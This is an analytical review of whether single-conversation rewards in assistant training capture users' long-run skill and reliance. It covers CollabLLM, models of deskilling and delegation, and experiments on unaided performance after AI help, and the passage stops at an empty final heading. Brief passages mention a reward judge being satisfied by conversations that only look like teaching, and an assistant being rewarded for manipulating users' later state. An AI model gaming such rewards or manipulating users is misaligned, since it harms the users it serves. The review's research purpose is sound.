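# Single-conversation rewards and the long-run capability and independence of AI users

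## What a conversation-level reward measures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of writing. Developers then train them to answer questions and carry out requests, and much of this training uses scores. A person or another model rates what the model writes, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of writing more likely. The usual published methods score a single reply, though some newer ones score a whole conversation. But people use an assistant for months or years, and their ability to do things without one may grow or shrink over that time. It is an open question whether a score for one reply or conversation can account for such slow changes.

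A session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and an assistant. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the assistant is available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does a similar task without it. One can improve without the other. A student with an assistant might hand in better essays every month but write no better alone in June than in January.

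### From single replies to whole conversations

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train the language model on examples of requests with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it. They then collect people's preferences between replies to the same prompt and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a numerical score. Finally, the language model replies to a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to produce replies that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Language models now do some of the rating that people used to do.

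Reinforcement learning generally deals with sequences of actions. In a game, each move changes the position from which the player makes the next one, and the algorithm can credit a move with a win that comes much later. Lambert explains that RLHF usually drops this part. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so a reply does not affect the next prompt, and the whole reply counts as one action with one reward. The training objective's horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts consequences, is therefore typically a single step. Developers can model a conversation as a longer problem, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often the leading companies do so, because those companies do not publish their full training recipes.

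### The CollabLLM reward

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) lengthened the reward's horizon and published all the details. They argue that the single-step reward causes a familiar fault in assistants, which is to answer a vague request at once by guessing what the user wants. A clarifying question solves nothing by itself, so a rater who looks only at that reply has little reason to score it well. Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by the conversation that follows from it.

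Suppose a conversation is under way and the model proposes a reply. The training software plays the conversation forward from that reply several times, with the assistant on one side and a simulated user on the other. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user during training or testing. A scoring function then rates each of the resulting conversations as a whole, including the part that came before the reply, and the average of those ratings is the reward for the reply. Wu and colleagues call it the multiturn-aware reward, MR. In simplified notation:

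$$\mathrm{MR}(m) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^*(t_i \mid g), \qquad t_i = h + m + f_i$$

Here $m$ is the proposed reply, $h$ the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and $g$ the user's goal. Each $f_i$ is one simulated continuation, and joining the three pieces gives a whole conversation $t_i$. Strictly, the reward is the average over every possible future, weighted by how likely each one is; Wu and colleagues estimate it from three samples, so $n$ is 3. The rating of a whole conversation, $R^*$, adds a term for task success to two terms for the quality of the interaction:

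$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1]$$

The first term compares the final product extracted from the conversation with a reference $y_g$. For a mathematics problem this means checking the answer, for code it means running tests, and for a document it means measuring how closely the wording matches an existing article. The second term is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was. The third is a length penalty of up to 1, based on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read and write.

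The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For the writing task, its instructions included the finished article it had to steer towards. It was also told to stay in character, be vague at first to save effort, make occasional mistakes, and send a fixed closing signal once it reached its goal or decided that the assistant could not help further.

In the paper's coding example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, making several assumptions, while the other asks which options the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply. A pure task score gives both zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The multiturn-aware reward is clearly higher for the question, because the user's answers lead to a correct function in the simulated continuations. Extending the horizon by a couple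 of turns was enough to reverse which reply training would reinforce, so it is reasonable to ask what effect extending it by a couple of months would have.

Training on this reward worked by its own measures. Wu and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and report average gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in rated interactivity over their best baseline, the same model prompted to ask questions. These are relative gains from a low base. For example, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

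The researchers also tested the assistant with 201 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with the original model, the prompted one or the trained one (CollabLLM). Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. About 57% of them rated their document very good, against 39% with the original. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", a benefit that might last beyond the conversation. The study did not test this, because it ended with the ratings and did not ask anyone to write a second piece alone.

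### Where the scoring stops

Simulating a conversation to its end for every candidate reply takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues look ahead at most two further turns. Their training conversations average about five turns, so the reward for an opening reply usually covers only the first three. They tested windows of one, two and three turns and found that longer ones generally did better, but chose two to limit the computation. Scoring also ends if the simulated user signals that the conversation is over.

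A conversation-level reward is computed over a whole conversation and nothing after it. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a second example in *UserRL*. They built eight practice environments with simulated users, including travel booking and a guessing game, and scored each conversation by adding up the rewards from its first turn to its last, either at full value or with later turns counting for less.

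$R^*$ depends only on the conversation $t$ and the goal $g$. If two users have word-for-word the same conversation, and only one comes away able to solve the next problem, both conversations get the same score. The reward can still reflect a lasting effect on the user, but only to the extent that the text of the conversation predicts that effect, and only if whoever designed the scoring function made it sensitive to the right parts of the text.

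In the mathematics task, the length penalty $\lambda$ is 0.0005 per token. Suppose one conversation reaches the right answer in 600 tokens because the assistant writes out the solution, and another takes 1,400 because the assistant makes the user attempt each step. Task success is equal, but the length penalties are 0.3 and 0.7, so the second conversation needs an interactivity rating 0.4 higher to earn the same reward. It might get one, because Wu and colleagues' interactivity rubric reserves its top mark for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions and "significantly enhances understanding". But the judge rates only the text, so it can reward a conversation that looks like teaching whether or not the user learned anything.

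The simulated user does not reveal long-run effects either, because it starts each conversation with a goal but no history, and has no skills to lose by handing work over. The field currently judges simulators mostly by how well they imitate what users type. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Their largest model scored 0.85 on an index of statistical similarity to human messages, where 1 is a perfect match. A model of the same size that was only instructed to act like a user scored 0.51. This is a large improvement in realism within a session, but the index does not measure how a person changes between the first session and the tenth.

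### Performance during practice and lasting learning

Psychologists who study learning have long had reason to doubt that doing well in a session is good evidence of learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments on how the two differ. They define learning as relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour, the kind that supports later recall and use in new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. They conclude that performance is often an unreliable index of learning, and that some conditions improve one while harming the other.

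In the experiment from their review that looks most like working with an assistant, participants practised following a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements and some without. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests, but six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided participants had retained no more than people who had only watched. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) had students practise several types of problem, either one type at a time or in mixed order. Those who practised one type at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who practised in mixed order did far better a week later.

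A third result suggests that even testing people without help at the end of a session may not be enough to measure lasting learning. Participants read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it from memory. On an unaided test five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more, but the recall group remembered more when tested after two days or a week.

These experiments on practice schedules and human guidance, mostly with small, well-defined tasks, show that performance and learning can diverge, but not that they usually do. With an AI assistant, the two can also differ because the assistant does part of the work. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise education research for often conflating the two. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning and reported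 a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. They think most of that gain is probably immediate success on the task. But access to AI can also improve learning. In a randomised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students with access to AI scored higher on unaided tests, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

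Users' ratings of a session may be a poor measure of learning, because people tend to take ease during practice as a sign that they are learning. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a survey in which 93% of students judged cramming to be more effective than spreading study out, contrary to a century of evidence. A reward based on satisfaction would repeat this mistake. For example, Naous and colleagues train assistants on simulated users' ratings of each reply, from 1 to 5. They deliberately limit the simulated users' reasoning to things that real users can notice, such as bad formatting or a skipped instruction. That is sensible for modelling satisfaction, but it leaves out whatever users cannot judge about themselves.

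Deskilling and never-skilling are two harms that could build up unnoticed in this way. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse, and never-skilling is failing to acquire one because the assistant did the work from the start. Both terms are current in medical education. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines them in much this way and credits earlier work, including *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An experienced doctor who stops reading scans unaided may lose the skill, while a trainee who has never read one without software may never acquire it. Never-skilling is harder to detect because the trainee has no earlier skill level to compare with, so a researcher has to find comparable people who learned without the tool.

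Either harm can occur without lowering any term in the CollabLLM reward. Every answer can be right and every conversation short and pleasant while the user becomes less able to manage without the assistant. An assistant whose users are steadily improving could earn the same reward. Some researchers have responded by rewarding AI tutors for what a student gains within a conversation, and others by building benchmarks that run over several sessions. Whether either is necessary depends on how much of a user's later ability already shows in a single conversation, because that determines whether a score based only on that conversation can favour what is good for the user afterwards.

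## Mathematical models of skill and reliance over repeated use

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to count what happens after scoring stops. Suppose an algorithm trains a simulated robot to walk, and the software resets the robot after a fixed number of steps. If the task ends there, only the rewards collected so far matter. If the reset is just a convenience of training, the robot's final position matters too, because an upright robot could go on to earn more reward and a falling one could not. In the second case, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) defines the value of a state as the rewards up to the cut-off plus the discounted value of the state at the cut-off.

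### The value of the state a conversation leaves behind

The same sum applies to an assistant, with a conversation in place of the training run and the user in place of the robot:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(t) + \gamma\, C(s')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the user's state (skills, habits, beliefs) at the start, $t$ is the conversation, $R(t)$ is its immediate reward, and $s'$ is the user's state afterward. $C(s')$ is the continuation value, the expected later benefit of that state in future conversations and in whatever the user does alone. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later benefits count. The equation only divides the total into a part that falls inside the conversation and a part that falls after it, and is not a claim about people. A conversation-level reward can therefore rank two replies correctly only if it contains a good estimate of the second part, or if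 both replies leave the user equally well off.

Pardo and colleagues call it "a common mistake" to treat a time limit in training as a real ending. In one of their tests, a one-legged simulated robot that learned to cover the most ground in 300 steps ended by throwing itself forward, and would have fallen if the run had continued. When they added the value of the last state at each cut-off, a robot trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million. Reinforcement learning software distinguishes the two cases. In *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this kind of training, a true ending has a later value of zero, while an interrupted run needs a continuation value from outside. A conversation-level reward with no estimate of the user's later state in effect sets the value of everything after the conversation to zero.

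The robot's continuation value is fairly easy to learn because a position that ends one run occurs in the middle of others, so the training data include what follows it. Separate simulated conversations never include what happens after the last message.

An invented example with ten sessions shows how much the missing term can matter. An assistant that gives answers earns a reward of 0.9 per session and leaves the user's unaided skill at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant that coaches earns only 0.7 per session, because coaching is slower and more annoying, but leaves unaided skill at 0.8. If final skill has weight $L$, the totals are

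$$\text{answers: } 10 \times 0.9 + 0.3L = 9 + 0.3L, \qquad \text{coaching: } 10 \times 0.7 + 0.8L = 7 + 0.8L.$$

Coaching wins only when $L$ is greater than 4. One way to read $L$ is as the number of later tasks the user will have to do alone, each worth as much as their skill at it. Someone facing five such tasks should prefer the coach, and someone who will always have the assistant may be right to prefer the answers. A conversation-level reward without the skill term picks the answers in every session, whatever $L$ is. (Counting the user's later state has its own danger, since it can also reward an assistant for manipulating that state.)

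The example does not prove that training needs a longer horizon, because a conversation-level reward could add $L$ times the skill gained in each session. If the difference in skill builds up evenly, it grows by 0.05 per session, so the added term would outweigh the 0.2 gap in immediate reward once $L$ exceeded 4. This would work if someone could measure such a small gain within one session, and if a unit of skill were worth the same to every user at every stage.

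*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the value of skill is an output of the model. A worker is either low-skilled or high-skilled and faces training, routine and novel tasks. A low-skilled worker who does a training task alone earns 10 and has a 30% chance of becoming high-skilled. Delegating it to the AI earns 15 but teaches the worker nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, working alone gives up 5 now and gains 0.27 times the difference in value between being high-skilled and low-skilled, so it is worthwhile if that difference exceeds about 18.5. On a routine task, the chance of improvement is only 5%, so the difference would have to exceed about 111 to justify giving up the same 5. The optimal worker does the training tasks alone and delegates the routine ones.

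The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the payoffs for novel tasks, where a high-skilled person earns 100 and the AI earns 1. Yang and colleagues justify this gap by saying that AI cannot finish truly novel tasks, although their introduction describes AI quickly solving mathematical conjectures. If the AI could do novel tasks too, people would have much less reason to train.

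### Skill and delegation together

Yang and colleagues' worker plans ahead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does not, and who hands more work to the AI whenever the AI has been doing better. The person faces a steady supply of similar tasks. Their unaided skill is $\theta$, from 0 to 1, and their delegation level $p$ is the share of these tasks they hand over. The AI's skill is $a$. Two equations give the rate at which skill and delegation change:

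$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - D\,p\,\theta\right]$$

$$\dot{p} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-a)^2\right]$$

In the first equation, the term $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ represents learning from the tasks the person still does alone, and it shrinks as they have less left to improve. The term $Dp\theta$ represents decay from disuse, with strength $D$. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end. In the second equation, $(1-\theta)^2$ is the person's expected loss on a task, a measure of how far their work falls short, and $(1-a)^2$ is the AI's. Delegation rises while the AI's loss is smaller than the person's and falls while it is larger, at a speed set by $\kappa$, and the equation has no term for future outcomes.

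If delegation stays fixed, for example because an employer sets it, skill has a single equilibrium:

$$\theta^{\infty}(p) = \frac{1-p}{1-p+Dp}$$

With $D = 2$, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up at a skill of 0.54, and one who delegates 10% ends up at 0.82. These final levels are the same for any starting skill above zero, so someone who cuts back on delegation will recover.

When delegation follows observed performance, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A saddle point, a balance that almost any disturbance upsets, lies between them. With an AI skill of 0.5 and $D = 2$, it is at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3. A curve through the saddle point separates people who end up skilled from those who do not. In this example, a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% of their tasks practises enough to overtake the AI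 and then delegates less and less, while one who delegates 36% falls behind it and delegates more and more. The curve never falls as skill rises, so beginners can generally delegate less than experts before losing their skill.

Better AI enlarges the region that ends in low skill. The AI's skill appears only in the second equation, so raising it widens the range of human skill over which delegation grows without speeding up learning. At an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle point moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. With the weaker AI, someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of their tasks is safely below the curve and ends up fully skilled. With the stronger AI, the same person gets better work on every delegated task, but the curve is at most 0.11 at their skill level, so they are above it and end up with no skill.

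Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse than they would have done without it. In their standard example, a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The person's average loss starts at 0.327, compared with 0.36 without the AI, so scores for assisted performance would at first show an improvement. As the AI gets better, it can take much longer for the person to start doing worse than they would have done without it.

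However, this theorem depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising without AI approaches perfect skill. The AI in the model always falls short of perfection, so a person who practises eventually overtakes it. On many tasks, most people level off well below perfection. If they also level off below the AI, the proof does not apply, and relying on the AI could produce better work in the long run as well as the short run.

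The curve also creates a problem for the simple correction in the ten-session example. A small gain in skill can decide the long-run outcome for a person close to the curve but hardly matters for a person far from it. A reward that adds a fixed amount per unit of skill would be too small for the first person and too large for the second. To set it properly, a developer would need to know each user's skill and delegation level.

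Huang and Vishnoi consider a blunter remedy, a fixed penalty $\lambda$ on every delegated task, which they suggest could represent a training objective that rewards practice. The person then delegates as if the AI had a lower skill $\hat{a}$, where $(1-\hat{a})^2 = (1-a)^2 + \lambda$. With an AI skill of 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 is enough to restore the curve for an AI skill of 0.5, and the person who would have lost the skill keeps it. Because the penalty applies to each task separately, a conversation-level reward could include it without looking ahead, provided that the penalty changed what users delegated. But it would also fall on people who had good reason to delegate.

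### Firms, populations and fitted data

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models skill as a series of levels. People move up faster when they make more effort, and they move down at a constant rate. Each person makes just enough effort to bring the total input to a task up to a target, so they reduce their effort by the amount the AI contributes. Aouad and colleagues prove that more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downward, meaning that the share of people at or below any given level stays the same or grows. The long-run distribution does not depend on where people start, so, unlike in some models of this kind, starting with low skill does no permanent damage.

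If the AI is fully reliable, more AI never lowers output at a given skill level in this model, but average output can still fall because more people are at the lower levels. This happens only if AI reduces learning by proportionately more than it raises output and skills decay fast enough. To illustrate the role of decay with made-up rates, suppose there are two skill levels and AI halves the rate of climbing from 0.2 to 0.1. If the rate of slipping is 0.1, the share of people on the upper level falls from 67% to 50%. If the rate of slipping is 0.01, it falls only from 95% to 91%. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect little trouble with foundational skills that people rarely lose, and more with new and advanced ones, such as using an unfamiliar programming library. They assume that people ignore the long-term effects of AI use on their own skill, but report that average output can still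 fall when people take those effects into account.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models, from a firm's point of view, how much of a task to route through a worker who is less productive than the firm's AI. A firm that looks only one period ahead doesn't involve the worker at all, because involvement lowers output today. A firm that looks two periods ahead may choose a target skill and involve workers just enough to reach it, so that someone can step in when the AI fails. The target depends on how often the AI will fail, not on how good it is when it works. The continuation value of a worker's skill to the firm is therefore a kind of insurance, and it shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable.

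A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because the worker gets less practice. With the learning and erosion rates that Singh and colleagues use for illustration, a worker needs an involvement of 57% to keep their skill steady when the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% when it fails 5% of the time.

The worker may value the skill for other reasons, such as finding another job. Singh and colleagues find that this can change the firm's policy if workers are free to leave, because jobs that build skill attract people. Otherwise the firm has no reason to consider the skill's value to the worker. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises a related result by Caosun and Aral, who define an "augmentation trap" as a case where AI leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes. This can happen if whoever sets the level of AI use has a shorter planning horizon than the workers, or if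 the firm ignores what workers themselves gain from being skilled. A developer who scores only single conversations has a much shorter horizon than any user.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members tend to copy peers who are doing better, with or without AI. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work, which has a value of 1. Once everyone relies on AI, the value of AI-assisted work has to drop to 0.32, in the standard case, before unaided work can spread again, because the first people to go back have lost their skill and must regain it before anyone wants to copy them. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, which makes return easier, but the speed at which skills erode has no effect on it. A period of low prices could therefore leave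 a population dependent on AI after prices had gone back up.

These models all use chosen parameter values, but in *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to estimate some from data. Their two equations resemble Huang and Vishnoi's but add a term for social pressure to delegate. They fit forgetting rates to published results on mathematics students, endoscopists, satellite navigation users and airline pilots, getting rates from 0.047 per session for the students to 0.002 per month for the pilots. In their simulations, people's long-run capability stays above 0.8 while the AI's capability is below 0.8. It drops to 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85, which they call a critical threshold, and to 0.16 at an AI capability of 0.90.

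The fits are much weaker evidence than they look. Each forgetting rate comes from one observed decline over one length of time. A 17% decline over four sessions gives a rate of 0.047, but a decline of 5% or 50% would have given a different rate with an equally perfect fit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". The students' 17% is also a shortfall against classmates without AI, so it may reflect never-skilling more than forgetting. A larger analysis of school test scores from 15 countries has 102 data points, but it uses internet adoption as the measure of delegation, and many other things changed in those countries' schools over the same two decades. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they describe as a hypothesis. GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, according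 to their conversion of benchmark scores.

### What the results depend on

Some of the more alarming conclusions come from assuming that beginners learn slowly. Park and colleagues make the speed of learning roughly proportional to a person's existing skill, so someone near zero hardly learns at all. They conclude that a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. But people do learn skills from nothing, with teachers and textbooks, and when Park and colleagues allow more of this kind of learning, recovery in their simulations is almost three times as fast. Huang and Vishnoi's first equation also makes learning slow near zero. Lambiotte assumes the opposite, that the least skilled people improve fastest, and still finds that a population can get stuck. Two stable outcomes therefore seem possible without slow relearning, though in Lambiotte's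 model they arise because people copy one another. A person in that model who decided to stop using AI would recover quite quickly.

Most of the models also treat skill as a single number. Huang and Vishnoi simulate a version with two skills that jointly determine performance, and find the same two outcomes. This version omits the possibility that people may use the time they save to get better at something else, which Park and colleagues test. If the AI is good at only one of two skills and the person puts all the saved time into the other, average capability ends up modestly above the level without AI. Once the AI is good at both, both skills collapse. I expect the first situation to describe much ordinary delegation, but a conversation-level reward can't account for it because the transcript doesn't show how the user spent the saved time.

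Averages over many users also hide how skill is distributed between people who use AI and people who do not. Lambiotte shows that two populations with the same share of AI users and the same mean skill can end up in opposite states, depending on which group is more skilled. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) similarly treats a population's lock-in to AI and a widening gap between individuals' skills as separate outcomes.

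The assumption that matters most for training assistants is that people learn nothing from work the AI does for them. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) relaxes it slightly, with a simulation in which AI use teaches far less than working alone, but more than nothing. Huang and Vishnoi add a term of strength $\beta$ that pulls the user's skill towards the AI's. The low-skill outcome then settles at

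$$\theta_{\text{low}} = \frac{\beta a}{\beta + D}$$

instead of at zero. With an AI skill of 0.8 and $D = 2$, a $\beta$ of 2 gives a skill of 0.4, and a $\beta$ of 8 gives 0.64. The trap is still there, but at 0.64 it might not be much of a trap. The same term pulls down anyone whose skill is above the AI's, which seems less plausible for a person who is studying the AI's work critically.

An assistant's behaviour could plausibly change $\beta$ a great deal. Contractor and Reyes's experiment, where the gains lasted only for students who used AI as a tutor, suggests this. Yet in all these models the amount of learning per delegated task is fixed, and the only choice is how much to delegate. The models therefore can't show what would happen if training changed the assistant so that each conversation taught more, which is the purpose of a better reward.

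Huang and Vishnoi explain how a researcher could estimate their model for real users. Delegation is easy to measure because usage records show which tasks people hand over. Unaided skill is harder to measure because people choose which tasks to do themselves and may keep the ones they find easy. The researcher would therefore have to give users randomly chosen tasks without AI at regular intervals. The worked example so far uses invented data, in which a person's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over four periods while delegation rises from 20% to 38%. Real data would count against the model if the side of the estimated curve a person was on did not predict how well they later worked alone, or if early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally able.

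## Experiments that take the assistant away

Researchers have run short versions of the check that Huang and Vishnoi propose. They give a randomly chosen group of people an assistant during practice, let everyone else practise without one, and then set both groups the same test with no assistant. The first group's practice scores measure how well people perform with the assistant, and the test scores measure how well they perform without it. Because the groups are random, a difference in test scores too large to be luck must come from having had the assistant during practice.

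The test is usually a near-transfer test, meaning a new problem that needs the same method as the practised one. Some researchers also test people before they practise so that they can calculate a learning gain, the change in unaided performance between the two tests. A conversation-level reward could take into account how people perform during practice, but not how they perform on the test. If practice and test scores always rose together, rewarding good practice would be enough.

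People in the comparison group also improve with practice. A lower test score in the assistant group therefore means that people learned less than they would have by working alone, not necessarily that they got worse.

### Lower scores after the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, the hardest of which looked like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). For the first 12 problems, just over half the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct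 answers and anyone could skip a problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

People with the AI solved more of the practice problems. On the last three they did worse than the control group:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
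| 2. Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Some of the 17-point gap in Experiment 1 probably comes from a flaw that Liu and colleagues point out. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this filter with the AI's answers. The exclusion rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

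Experiment 2 fixed this with a pretest. All 667 recruits first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based only on those answers. The two groups then lost similar shares, 11.7% with the AI and 12.9% without. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and was removed at the same time as the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time).

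In Experiment 3, Liu and colleagues switched to reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Participants answered five with or without the AI, then three alone. Both gaps were significant.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap, but skipping does not explain the whole gap between the groups. In Experiment 2, the AI group solved about 79% of the fraction problems they attempted, and the control group solved about 83%. For reading, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

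For fractions, Experiment 2 is the better guide, and its effect is small (0.20 standard deviations). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this literature, reports an effect of about 0.42 for Liu and colleagues' trials as a whole, but that is the result for reading alone.

Even the 6 points may not all be lost learning. Liu and colleagues urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the AI, so the control group may have been better prepared to continue when the sidebars disappeared. Losing a source of instant answers is also a bigger letdown than losing three worked examples, and people who expect no reward for being right might stop trying for a few minutes. One of the three test problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, so people who had worked it out themselves may have remembered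 it. A longer gap before the test would help separate these explanations.

Liu and colleagues' participants were adults doing school arithmetic, which most had presumably learned long ago. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that was new to their participants. They paid 52 programmers who regularly used Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution to either task. All could search the web and were told to finish as fast as they could, within 35 minutes. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts the tasks had covered.

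The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which develops Claude and supported the research through its fellowship programme. (Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but its true size is quite uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

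The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Several of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required the ideas that the quiz tested. A rater reading the conversation would see code that runs the first time as a complete success.

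In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, but undetected cheating may still have made their comparison somewhat less clear.

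### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

To improve an assistant, a developer needs to know whether a different kind of help would avoid the loss. In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and their colleagues compared two chatbots in about fifty mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports the results, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

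Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one they had practised. During practice, the control classes had their notes and textbooks. The other classes had laptops with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. GPT Base behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had a longer prompt with the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students commonly make, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

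Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to each condition, which normally risks comparing a strong class with a weak one. But the school places students in regular classes at random, and the main analysis excludes honours classes, which the school fills differently. Both the practice and the exam counted towards grades, so the students had more reason to try than Liu and colleagues' participants did.

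On a scale from 0 to 1, the control students averaged 0.28 in practice. GPT Base raised this by 0.137, or 48%, and GPT Tutor by 0.361, or 127%. On the exam, the control students averaged 0.32. GPT Base students scored 0.054 lower, which is 17% lower but only about 5 marks out of 100 because the control average was low. GPT Tutor students scored 0.004 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

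Students did not choose their chatbot, so this is good evidence that the form of help changes what people can do afterwards. Both chatbots used the same underlying model with different instructions. But GPT Tutor's instructions gave it the correct answers as well as telling it to withhold them, while GPT Base had to work the answers out itself. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its students might have done badly on the exam because it misled them.

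Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which GPT Base often made errors with problems on which it rarely did. Its errors badly hurt students' practice scores but had much less effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. For errors of logic, the most common kind, the extra loss on the exam was indistinguishable from zero. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers conclude that students were harmed mainly by using the chatbot as a "crutch".

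This experiment is less damaging to short-horizon rewards than the 17% suggests. A developer who had scored the two chatbots on practice results alone would have chosen GPT Tutor, which was also the better one for the exam. But GPT Tutor's lead in practice seems to depend on GPT Base being wrong so often. For problems on which GPT Base made no errors, the regression puts its benefit in practice at 0.36, against 0.34 for GPT Tutor. Current models rarely fail at high-school mathematics, so practice scores would probably no longer give a developer any reason to prefer hints. (On the same error-free problems, the estimated exam loss from GPT Base is 0.035, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The analysis makes the crutch explanation likelier without settling it.)

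Asking students would not have exposed the problem either. GPT Base students did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than they would have otherwise. GPT Tutor students wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

### What people did with the help

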